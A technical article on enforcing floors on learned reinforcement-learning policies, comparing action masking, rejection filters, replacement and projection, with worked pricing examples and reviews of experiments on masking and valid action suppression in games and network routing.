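# Enforcing floors on learned policies: constrained action spaces and rejection filters

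## What a floor is and four ways to enforce it

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, which a computer has fitted to data or worked out by trial and error. Online shops use such rules to set prices, robots use them to set motor torques, and building operators use them to run cooling plants. People who deploy a policy usually attach conditions to it. The shop must not sell below a certain price, the robot must keep its distance from people, and a new pricing system must bring in at least most of the revenue the old one did. Each of these conditions is a floor, a minimum that a decision, or a running total of decisions, must meet.

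An engineer can enforce the floor by removing forbidden actions from the set the policy chooses from. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the policy unchanged and add a filter that checks each sampled action, discards it if it breaks the floor, and samples again. With unlimited tries, the two methods produce exactly the same behaviour. Most of the differences between them arise because real filters stop after a limited number of tries.

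The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for learning sequences of decisions from their consequences. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent's policy picks an action based on the current state, which is a summary of the present situation. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in the state where it was taken. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Many policies assign a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s, and the computer draws one action according to these probabilities. When the state is fixed, we can shorten this to π(a).

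The randomness allows exploration, since an agent that always repeats the action with the best record so far never finds out whether another one is better. The simplest setting with this problem is the bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play next. Actions in a basic bandit do not change any state. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) treats pricing as a bandit problem. A shop offers each arriving customer a price p and receives p if the customer buys, and nothing otherwise. It never learns what that customer would have done at another price, so it has to offer some customers prices that may turn out badly. A price floor limits which prices the shop may try.

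### Per-decision floors, cumulative floors and average constraints

A per-decision floor applies to every action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives as examples a minimum distance to obstacles, a limit on motor torque, and a maximum dose at each step of a treatment. Torque and dose limits are ceilings, but a ceiling on torque is mathematically equivalent to a floor of zero on the remaining headroom. Most research uses costs that must stay below a threshold.

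Bandit researchers tend to set floors relative to existing practice. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), the learner knows the expected reward of a baseline policy in each round, and every action it takes must have an expected reward of at least 1−α times that amount. If the old price list has expected revenue of 100 a day and α is 0.1, each day's choice must have expected revenue of at least 90. A day that brings in 70 through bad luck does not break this floor, because the floor applies to expected revenue. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same round-by-round rule.

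A cumulative floor applies to the running total since the start. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) models a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline "uniformly over time". With the same numbers as before, the total after t days must be at least 90t. If the first three days bring in 120 each, the total is 360, which already meets the floor for day four, so the company could earn nothing that day. A per-decision floor would still require 90. On day one, the two requirements are the same because there is no earlier surplus. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), which is aimed at health care and investment, applies its cumulative floor to the reward actually received, a stricter requirement than a floor on expected reward.

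An average constraint is weaker than either because it limits only an expected long-run quantity, and single actions may exceed the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations because the expected sum of costs has the same structure as the expected sum of rewards, so the usual algorithms still apply. A policy that earns 200 or 0 on the toss of a coin averages 100 and satisfies an average floor of 90, but it has an even chance of being below a cumulative floor on the first evening. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, similarly object that methods for average constraints do not enforce limits on the action at every step.

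Masks and filters check one action at a time, so they can enforce a per-decision floor directly. Tracking the total earned so far turns a cumulative floor into a per-decision floor that changes with the state. On day t, the company must earn at least 90t minus that total. Enforcing this floor requires knowing beforehand what an action will earn, or at least a lower bound on it.

Wachi and colleagues prove a version of this conversion for costs. The agent tracks a remaining budget η, which starts at the total allowance. After a step with cost c, the budget becomes (η − c)/γ, where γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. Total cost stays within the allowance if and only if every step's cost stays within the budget remaining at that step. The proof requires that costs are never negative, so an overspent budget cannot recover, and a check at the end detects any overspending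 that a check at every step would. Revenue measured against a baseline can fall below the floor and recover, so a check at the end can miss a shortfall that a check at every step would detect. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier work required the floor only at one fixed time in the future, which lets a company run up losses before then.

An average constraint can also serve as a cautious substitute for a guarantee about whole runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires all T+1 steps of a run to be safe with probability at least 1−δ. To enforce this, it scores each unsafe step 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe step −δ/(T+1), and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so the guarantee follows. But a policy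 can meet the guarantee and still violate the constraint. If one run in a hundred spends 50 steps in unsafe states and the rest stay safe, the chance of an unsafe run is 1%, well within a δ of 5%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the limit.

The surveys appear to disagree about which kind of requirement is harder. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* calls per-step constraints significantly harder to handle than long-run ones, because the policy must stay within the safe region regardless of random outcomes. Wachi and colleagues call per-step constraints easier, "both theoretically and empirically". The surveys seem to be describing different difficulties. A per-decision floor leaves no slack, so it is hard to satisfy. But checking it requires looking at only one action, so it is comparatively easy to enforce.

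### Masking, rejection, replacement and projection

The feasible set contains the actions that meet the floor in the current state. The proposal policy, π, is the learned policy's distribution over actions before any masking or filtering. The acceptance probability, Z, is the probability that an action drawn from π is feasible. For finitely many actions, Z is the sum of π(a) over the feasible set.

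In practice, "feasible" means "passes the check". *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the safe actions from the possibly smaller set that a verification procedure can certify as safe. The procedure never certifies an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one. None of the methods below can execute a policy's action that fails the check, so all of them may block safe actions.

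**Action masking** gives infeasible actions zero probability before the policy chooses. A neural network typically outputs one score per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, replace the logit of each invalid action with a large negative number such as −10⁸, whose exponential is practically zero. In their example, four actions start with probability 0.25 each, and masking one raises the other three to 0.33. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses negative infinity, so masking one of three equally likely actions changes their probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

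**A rejection filter** draws an action from the proposal policy, tests it, and if it fails, discards it and draws again. The logits stay unchanged. Hung and colleagues build their method for robots and network resources around this loop. The filter is attractive because it needs only a yes-or-no test for one action at a time, whatever shape the feasible set has. A general-purpose mask on a finite list has to test every action before the first draw, so the filter takes far less computation when each test is slow and most proposals pass.

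**Replacement** executes a substitute when the proposed action fails. Krasowski and colleagues find two kinds of substitute in the literature: an action drawn uniformly at random from the feasible set, or the output of a fail-safe controller, a simple backup that always has a safe action ready. The random draw requires computing the whole feasible set, so when there is no time for that, only the backup controller can be used.

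**Projection** replaces a failed action with the nearest feasible one. If a single price has a floor of 10, projection raises any lower price to 10, which is called clipping. Projection requires a way to measure the distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a discrete set of actions may not have a sensible one. It is not obvious, for example, which legal chess move is nearest to an illegal one. With many continuous dimensions, finding the nearest point usually means solving a small optimisation problem at every step, and Hung and colleagues designed their filter largely to avoid that computation.

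### Why unlimited rejection and masking agree

The probability that a rejection filter ends up with a particular feasible action a follows from adding up the ways it can happen. The filter can accept a on the first draw, with probability π(a). It can fail once, with probability 1−Z, and then draw a, or fail twice and then draw a, and so on. Hence

P(a) = π(a) + (1−Z)π(a) + (1−Z)²π(a) + … = π(a)/Z,

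because the series 1 + (1−Z) + (1−Z)² + … sums to 1/Z. An infeasible action has probability zero.

Masking gives the same distribution. If l(a) is the logit of action a and S is the sum of exp(l(b)) over all actions b, then the proposal policy is π(a) = exp(l(a))/S. Masking removes the infeasible actions from the sum in the denominator, which reduces it to ZS. The masked probability of a feasible action is therefore exp(l(a))/(ZS) = π(a)/Z. The common result is the truncated policy, which is the proposal policy restricted to the feasible set and rescaled to sum to one.

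Hung and colleagues derive a pass-or-fail check from the general theory of acceptance-rejection sampling. In this method, a program draws from one distribution and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a different distribution. If the target is the truncated policy, the acceptance probability is one for every feasible action, so the program only needs to check whether each action it draws is feasible.

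The argument assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same policy in the same state. It also assumes that the test always gives the same result for the same action, that Z is above zero, and that the loop runs until an action passes. The equivalence holds only for masks that truncate the policy's distribution. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a "mask" that rescales the full range of actions to fit the feasible range, so the middle of one maps to the middle of the other. Its output is always feasible but generally does not follow the truncated distribution.

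The expected number of draws, E, follows from a similar argument. Each attempt uses one draw, and with probability 1−Z the program starts over, so E = 1 + (1−Z)E, which gives E = 1/Z. The chance that k draws all fail is (1−Z)^k.

These two expressions describe most of the drawbacks of a rejection filter, which can grow steeply as the floor rises. Suppose the policy proposes a continuous price from a normal distribution. With the floor one standard deviation above the mean, Z is 0.159 and a feasible price takes 6.3 draws on average. At two standard deviations it takes 44, and at three about 740.

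A rejection filter can need many more draws when it enforces several floors at once. Suppose ten products each have their own price floor, and each proposed price has an independent 0.30 chance of passing. A filter that redraws all ten prices until they pass together needs about 169,000 draws. A filter that redraws each price separately needs about 33 single-price draws in total and produces the same final distribution. Separate checks work here because each floor involves only one product, but they would not work for a floor on the basket's total margin.

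A program can sometimes sample directly from the policy's values above the floor, so it needs only one draw and rejects nothing. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, use a standard method for a single bounded quantity. F(x) is the proposal policy's probability of a value up to x. With a floor at l and no upper limit, the program draws a number y uniformly between 0 and 1 and takes the action at which F reaches F(l) + y(1 − F(l)). If the policy is a normal distribution and the floor is one standard deviation above the mean, F(l) is 0.841, and a y of 0.5 gives a price about 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The method extends to several dimensions if the policy treats them independently and each has its own lower and upper bound.

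For feasible sets with more awkward shapes, Stolz and colleagues compared samplers on 6,000 randomly generated problems with two to six dimensions. A random walk inside the feasible set was typically the slowest, though its times varied little. Pure rejection was typically faster but occasionally took extremely long. A combined method, which tries rejection up to 100 times and then switches to the random walk, removed the extreme cases and also shortened the typical time in the lower dimensions. Both stages aim to sample from the truncated policy, so the switch does not favour any particular action. However, the random walk needs a convex set, meaning one without holes or dents. For other shapes, Stolz and colleagues advise capping the number of rejection attempts and then, where possible, falling back on an action already known to be feasible, though they note that this "introduces a bias".

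### Five prices and a floor of 10

A small example illustrates the size of that bias. A shop's policy proposes one of five prices, and the floor is 10. Prices 8 and 9 fail, so Z is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. A mask divides each surviving probability by 0.30. Unlimited rejection produces the same probabilities and takes 3.3 draws on average. Suppose instead that the program stops after five failed draws and charges 10. This happens in 0.70⁵, or 16.8%, of cases.

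| Price | Proposal policy | Mask or unlimited rejection | Five draws, then 10 | Clipping | Random feasible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Mean price | 9.10 | 10.67 | 10.55 | 10.20 | 10.90 |

All four enforcement columns keep prices at or above the floor, so an audit for violations alone would not distinguish them. Yet the shop charges 10 to half of its customers under one method and to 85% of them under another. Clipping moves all of the 0.70 probability that the policy gave to prices below the floor onto the floor price. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same effect for continuous actions, where projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the feasible set and the agent explores the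 boundary far more than the interior. Random replacement distorts the policy in the opposite way by spreading the 0.70 evenly, so price 12, which the policy had rated half as attractive as 11, ends up almost level with it.

This affects what the shop can learn. Over 1,000 customers, it would try price 12 about 167 times with a mask, 139 times with the capped filter and 50 times with clipping. If 12 is the best price, the shop would be slow to discover it with clipping. Experiments with games also show fairly clearly which probabilities the learning algorithm should use in its updates.

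If the capped filter allows at most k draws before using a fixed fallback price, the final distribution is a mixture of the truncated policy, with weight 1 − (1−Z)^k, and the fallback, with weight (1−Z)^k. With k = 1 and a fallback of 10, the probability of price 10 is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85, the same as under clipping. The probability falls to 0.75 with two draws, 0.58 with five and 0.51 with ten. So in this example, clipping is equivalent to a rejection filter with one draw, and masking to one with no limit on draws. The match with clipping depends on having one floor and one ordered quantity, so that every failed price has the same nearest feasible price.

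The bias also depends on the policy, which changes as it learns. If the shop's policy gave feasible prices a total probability of only 0.05, all five draws would fail 77% of the time, and the shop would mostly use its fallback. A cap on draws can therefore dominate behaviour early in training even if it is harmless later, once the policy has moved towards feasible actions.

### Discarded draws and refused actions

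The phrase "wasted samples", common in comparisons of masks and filters, covers two different losses. When a filter discards a price of 8 before any customer has seen it, the shop loses only a little computing time. When a policy without a mask or filter sends an invalid action to the environment and the environment rejects it, the agent has used up an interaction.

Huang and Ontañón measured this second loss in a small strategy game with at most 200 steps per episode. On their largest map, 24 by 24 cells, only two of the 576 cells usually held a unit that the agent could command, so a uniformly random choice of cell was valid about 0.35% of the time. One agent, trained without a mask or a penalty for invalid choices, still selected an invalid unit about 198 times per episode in its last ten training episodes. It spent nearly the whole game on orders that did nothing. An internal filter with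 the same odds would also have been inefficient, needing 288 draws on average for each valid choice, but those draws would not have used up any steps of the game.

The documentation of pyRDDLGym, a Python package for simulating planning problems, shows both situations. In its elevator example, an agent picks actions at random, and each elevator may do only one thing at a time. It can open its door, close its door or move. When the agent orders an elevator to open and close its door at the same time, the action fails the simulator's check and the simulation stops with an error. The documented fix is a short loop that keeps drawing actions until one passes the same check, "at the expense of some extra computation". With this loop, the simulation runs to the end.

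How much each loss matters depends on the application. Customers and patients are scarce, and real robots break, so saving an interaction is worth almost any amount of computing. In a fast simulator, an interaction may take hardly more computing than a draw. A robot that must send a motor command every few milliseconds falls in between. Its discarded draws are internal, but if they use up the available time, the command arrives late and the loss extends beyond the computer.

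### No passing draw, or no feasible action

A filter that reaches its limit shows only that k draws failed. In the price example, five draws all fail about one time in six, although three of the five prices are acceptable. Longer runs of failures rule out larger values of Z only slowly. A hundred failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time if Z were 0.03, and no finite number of failures can show that Z is zero.

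Feasible actions can exist even when Z is zero, because Z measures only how much probability the policy puts on them. If a policy always proposes 8, Z is zero even though three of the five prices on the list are feasible. A filter would keep drawing 8 forever, but testing the five prices one by one would find an acceptable one on the third attempt.

Whether any action is feasible depends on the state and the floor, so no sampler can help if the shop raises its floor to 13 and the highest price on its list is 12. The loop in the pyRDDLGym example has no cap, so it would never end in a state without any legal action. A mask also fails when every action is infeasible, but the failure is harder to see. If the program overwrites all the logits with the same large negative number, softmax returns equal probabilities, and the agent picks an infeasible action at random without raising an error. If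 the program uses negative infinity instead, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which tends to get noticed.

Much of the theory, including the work of Hung and colleagues, assumes that every state has at least one feasible action. Krasowski and colleagues build this condition into the check, so an action passes only if every state it can lead to also has a passing action. An agent that starts in a state with a passing action will then have one throughout the episode. The check requires a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety, which many applications lack.

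Cumulative floors are particularly prone to leaving no feasible action, because past results decide what is feasible today. In the earlier example, the company must have earned at least 90t after t days, and this time the floor applies to revenue actually received. The company earns 90 a day for five days, which puts it exactly on the floor, and then, through bad luck, only 20 on day six. On day seven it needs 160 to get back to the floor. If its best action earns 130, the feasible set is empty, even though the same action would have met the floor on day one.

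If the program reaches its sampling limit, it can draw more samples, switch to another sampler, go through the list of actions, or use a fallback known to be feasible. If the feasible set is empty, every available action breaks the floor, so someone must have decided in advance which requirement to relax. Robot designers face this question when a controller rejects everything the policy proposes.

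## Game playing with and without an action mask

In a complicated game, most moves are illegal at any given moment. The strategy game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, according to Huang and Ontañón, including buying items the player cannot yet afford. A mask and an unlimited rejection filter choose among the legal moves with the same probabilities. But a learning agent also has to update its policy after each move, and the result depends on which probabilities the update uses.

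### How a mask changes the update

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it turned out well. The program computes the action's score, which is the gradient of its log-probability, and multiplies it by the return, the total reward that followed. It then moves the policy's parameters a small step in the direction of this product. For a softmax policy, the score's entry is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the chosen action a and −π(b) for the logit of every other action b.

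The shop in the earlier example proposes prices from 8 to 12 with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and its floor is 10. Suppose it charges 11.

| Price | Unmasked score | Masked score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 9 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 12 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 |

The masked score uses the truncated policy's probabilities, which are 0, 0, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Its entries for 8 and 9 are zero because the mask replaces those logits with a constant, so a small change in their original values would not affect the output. If the customer buys at 11, the unmasked update lowers the logits of 8 and 9, while the masked update leaves them unchanged.

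Huang and Ontañón prove that learning still works when an outside rule interferes with the policy's choices. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies these updates, applies to any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in its parameters. In a given state, a mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked score therefore gives a correct gradient for the masked policy, which is the one that chose the actions. The program has to store each state's mask along with the action, because a score computed later with a different mask would not be the score of the policy that chose the action.

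Huang and Ontañón call it "naive" masking when a program samples from the masked policy but updates with the unmasked score. A rejection filter has the same effect if the learner ignores the filter. The mistake is easy to make because the program already has π(11) = 0.10 from drawing the price. To get the correct probability, 0.33, it must divide by Z, which a filter never needs to compute. Z is a short sum for five prices but can be hard to calculate for continuous actions.

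According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), this pairing is common in work on shields (safety filters placed between a policy and its environment), but it breaks a standard condition for learning about one policy from another's actions. The condition is that every action the first policy might take has some chance of being tried. Prices 8 and 9 make up 70% of the shop's proposals, but no customer ever sees them, so the shop's data cannot show how well the proposal policy would do on its own. That matters less if the filter is permanent, since only the truncated policy ever sets a price.

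The last column of the table is the gradient of log Z, because the truncated policy satisfies log(π(a)/Z) = log π(a) − log Z. This difference is the same for every feasible price the shop might charge. The naive update therefore includes an extra push on the acceptance probability, up after a positive return and down after a negative one.

### Four strategies in a small strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with the alternatives in µRTS, the small strategy game described earlier. The agent controls a base and a worker. It earns one point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to the base. The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that makes several updates from each batch of experience and limits how much they can change the policy.

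Huang and Ontañón compared four strategies. Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action, some trained with a proper mask, and some trained with a naive one. The fourth strategy was to train agents with a proper mask and test them without it. The masks covered only which unit to command and which to attack, so an agent could still send its worker into a wall. Each setting ran for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four random seeds. The table gives average returns over the last ten episodes, with the share of training needed to reach a return of 40 in brackets.

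| Map | Best penalty setting | Proper mask | Naive mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 (14%) | 40.0 (9%) | 59.6 (12%) | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (14%) | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 (11%) | 40.0 (31%) | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 (18%) | 38.5 (49%) | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where a randomly chosen unit is valid 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.35% on the largest. On the largest map, masked agents earned their first point after about 350 steps, in their second game. Agents with penalties took 7,000 to 9,600 steps to earn theirs, and they scored too rarely to learn from it.

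With a deduction of 0.01 or 0.1, agents on the largest map had almost completely stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training, but they had not learned to harvest, and their returns were still 0.5 or lower. The largest deduction prevented learning on the 4×4 map, where the agents chose no invalid units and their returns were zero. All of these agents would have looked successful if only violations had been measured.

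Naive masking did much better than any penalty on the larger maps. On the 4×4 map it also beat the proper mask, because the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources there. It was slower on large maps, where it needed 49% of training to solve the task, compared with 18% for the proper mask. Huang and Ontañón also measured how much each update changed the policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies before and after the update. The divergence was far higher with naive masking, and they warned that such abrupt changes might hurt performance on harder tasks. Four seeds are too few to estimate the difference in speed precisely, but the proper mask was faster on all four maps.

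### What naive masking teaches the policy

Naive masking did better in a later experiment. Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same µRTS task but trained for 1,000,000 steps. Proper masking again solved the task soonest, after about 3% to 7% of training, but its returns were unstable and averaged 34, while naive masking's came close to 40. On the largest map, naive masking had the best result of any method, at 37.2.

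Hou and colleagues also prove a general version of the difference in the price table. They replace the return with the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average in that state. The naive update equals the proper update plus the advantage multiplied by the gradient of log Z. They interpret this extra term as a second objective that reduces the probability of invalid actions, and conclude that naive masking trains the masked and unmasked policies at the same time.

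That interpretation requires a positive multiplier, but an advantage is negative about as often as it is positive. If the advantages are exact, they average zero over the actions the masked policy takes, so the extra term cancels out, on average, in the first update from a new batch. PPO then makes further updates from the same batch; Huang and Ontañón used ten passes. By the second pass, the policy has shifted towards actions with positive advantages, so the average is above zero and the invalid logits start to fall. This probably explains why naively trained agents learn to avoid invalid moves. It also means that the effect depends on details of the algorithm unrelated to the floor.

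Hou and colleagues also tested a more deliberate method, which samples from the masked policy but optimises the unmasked one. It corrects for the mismatch by weighting each action by the ratio of its unmasked probability to its masked probability. At the start of an update, this ratio equals Z for every feasible action. In the price example, it is 0.10/0.33 = 0.30 for a price of 11.

PPO limits policy changes by not pushing an action's probability down any further once this ratio is below a threshold, typically 0.8. With Z at 0.30, the ratio for every feasible price starts below the threshold, so bad outcomes have no effect. Good outcomes still raise the probability of the chosen price and lower the probabilities of all the others, including 8 and 9. The proposal policy therefore moves towards the feasible set, but it learns little from feasible prices that did badly until Z has risen.

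### Removing the mask after training

The two µRTS studies report different results for how well an agent plays after its mask is removed. In Huang and Ontañón's experiment, agents trained with a proper mask kept a return of about 17 on the largest map, even though about 150 of their 200 choices per game were invalid. In the longer runs by Hou and colleagues, agents trained with a proper mask earned a small return on the 4×4 map and none on the others. Naively trained agents kept a return of roughly 30, and those trained with the weighted method did best.

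A proper mask gives an agent no reason to avoid invalid actions, so its behavior without the mask is a side effect of its other training. The price example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the shop stores one logit per price, with no neural network, and trains with a mask until it charges 12 in 98% of cases and 10 and 11 in 1% each. The logits of 8 and 9 have not moved, but the logit of 12 has risen so much that the unmasked policy now proposes a price below the floor only 26% of the time, down from 70%. The shop has learned only that 12 sells well, although the drop makes it look as if it has partly learned the floor.

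The logits in a neural network share parameters, so training on feasible actions can raise or lower the logits of infeasible ones. This could explain the different results in the two studies, one of which trained for twice as long as the other.

If a policy may have to act without its mask, designers can train it to follow the rule. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the total probability of invalid actions, 1 − Z. The program calculates this penalty from the policy's probabilities and the mask, so, unlike the penalties in µRTS, it does not require the agent to try an invalid action.

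Lassoued and colleagues train an agent to decide which job a factory should process next. They use the penalty for the schedule's fixed rules, such as the order of operations within a job. They use an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, since these are outside events and the agent gains nothing by learning to anticipate the mask. Similarly, a permanent price floor in a shop may be worth learning, but a floor that a manager sets for one weekend is not.

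Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026), in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation*, trained an agent to assign each incoming data connection a route and a block of spectrum in a fibre-optic network. When the network is busy, typically only 1% to 5% of the agent's actions are valid. Their method samples actions with a mask but optimises the unmasked policy. When they switched to ordinary masking, training failed to converge on either of their two large networks, and the agent rejected several times as many connections as a simple rule of thumb did. Their full method carried about 3% to 4% more traffic than that rule at the same low rejection rate.

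If Z drifts towards zero while the unmasked policy is being trained, the weights on the updates shrink and training becomes unstable. Doherty and colleagues therefore add a penalty of −log Z. Its gradient is 1/Z times that of the penalty on 1 − Z, so it is 20 times as large when Z is 0.05. They also scale down updates from states where Z is below 0.05. Without this scaling, training on the 100-node network improved at first and then collapsed.

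The experiment covered only one design, a transformer, a type of neural network that is hard to train by reinforcement learning. Many other agents have trained with ordinary masks without trouble, so the result does not count against masks in general. But it does show that the zeros in the masked score can have a drawback. They give the network no information about which actions are invalid, and some networks may need that information to learn useful features.

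### Valid action suppression

Huang and Ontañón's proof shows that masking is legitimate, but not why training without a mask goes so badly. Wasted steps are part of the reason. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify another in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. An agent that keeps trying an action where it is invalid can learn to avoid it everywhere, including the few places where it is needed.

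In their example, an agent walks along a corridor that ends in a staircase, the only place where it can descend. Everywhere else the descend command does nothing, so it is worse than walking on, and each update makes it less likely. The network uses the same parameters for the whole corridor, so these updates also lower the probability of descending at the staircase, which the agent has not yet seen. When the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries to descend, even though that is the only way to go further.

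The theorem describes policies that compute the logit of action a in state s as φ(s)·w(a). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, and w(a) is a list of weights for the action. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the output of the last layer before the logits. The action is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in a new state s*. There are n actions, and all of them start with probability 1/n in s*. The theorem has two conditions:

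- In every visited state, the invalid action has a lower expected return than the best valid action.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states. More exactly, the product of φ(s*) with a weighted average of the visited states' features is positive. The weights are larger where the policy still often tries the invalid action and where trying it does more harm.

Under these conditions, each update lowers the action's logit in s* by some positive amount. If K is the sum of these reductions, then before the agent first reaches s*,

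π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n.

The proof uses the fact that the softmax score sums to zero over all actions, so whenever one logit falls, the others rise by the same total amount. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum of the exponentials in the softmax denominator cannot fall below its starting level. The numerator shrinks by a factor of e^(−K), which gives the bound. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 0.023, and a K of 5.4 is enough to reduce it to about 0.0001.

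The suppression that Zabounidis and colleagues describe as exponential has a bound that is exponential in K, not in training time. Each reduction is proportional to how often the agent still tries the action in visited states, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rarer. In the simplest case, where the staircase and the corridor have identical features, the bound falls no faster than roughly one over the number of updates. That is still enough to make an action very rare in a long training run.

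Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. The bonus keeps the probability of the action from falling below exp(−r/(β(1−γ))), where r is the largest possible reward, β is the size of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. This limit offers little protection in practice. It is e^(−500,000) for the highest-scoring network in the study, which used a β of 0.002 and a γ of 0.999, if the largest reward is only 1.

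### Tests in Craftax and MiniHack

The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine dungeon floors. The agent can descend only when it stands on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Invalid actions have no effect and earn no reward, but they use up a step. Zabounidis and colleagues tracked the probability of descending in states where it was valid. Without a mask, this probability fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

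The unmasked agents recovered once they had reached enough ladders to relearn the value of descending. After a billion steps their average return was 43.9, against 45.6 for the masked agents. In a simpler version of the game with 17 actions, the same network scored slightly higher without a mask, 19.2 against 18.9. So in these tests suppression mostly made training take longer. An agent trained for fewer steps could easily finish training before it recovered, and a shop cannot wait through 100 million customers while its policy relearns a price.

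The theorem covers training in which the agent tries invalid actions and they score worse than valid ones, so it does not automatically apply to a rejection filter. If a filter discards a price of 8 before any customer sees it, that price never receives a poor return, and there is no return to which the theorem's first condition could apply. With the masked score, choosing a feasible action also does not directly lower the logits of infeasible ones.

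The case is less clear when the learner ignores the filter. The unmasked score for a price of 11 has entries of −0.40 and −0.30 for prices 8 and 9, so a good sale at 11 pushes both down even though neither was tried. Suppose the shop's floor is 10 for most products but 7 for clearance stock. If one network prices everything, the reductions could carry over to clearance items, where 8 is allowed and may be the best price. The penalties on low Z could have the same side effect, because they deliberately push infeasible actions down. The theorem gives no bound for either case, and the harm would depend on how well the network distinguishes clearance items from the rest.

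### Predicting the mask

A mask prevents suppression during training but leaves the agent dependent on it. In Craftax, the masked agent's return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when Zabounidis and colleagues removed the true mask. The agent's internal features were nearly the same in states where descending was valid and states where it was not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. Because the mask had always ruled out descending where it was invalid, training had not required the network to distinguish these states.

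Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask. For each action, an extra output estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask still restricts the agent's choices and supplies the correct answers for the predictor. After training, the agent can build its own mask by allowing every action with an estimate above 0.5.

A predicted action mask does no harm if it wrongly blocks an action the policy would never choose, but it changes the decision if it wrongly blocks the action the policy is most likely to choose. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weight each prediction error by how much it would change the policy. The agent using its own predicted masks had a return of 43.2 with this weighting, compared with 21.2 with a standard loss that ignored the policy.

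The score of 43.2 is close to the 43.9 of the agent trained and tested without a mask. Predicting the mask therefore did not lead to better play than unmasked training, but it avoided the long period of suppression and produced a list of predicted valid actions that people can inspect. With true masks at test time, the agent with the predictor reached 48.8, above the 45.6 of the agent trained with a mask alone. The two other network designs scored about the same or slightly lower with the predictor.

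The predictor was about 99% accurate, which still means an average of one error every two or three states, because it classifies 43 actions in each state. In Craftax, wrongly allowing an invalid action wastes one step, but wrongly allowing a price below the floor is a violation, so a shop that relied on a predicted mask would still need an exact check on the final price.

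## Rejection sampling for robots and bike sharing

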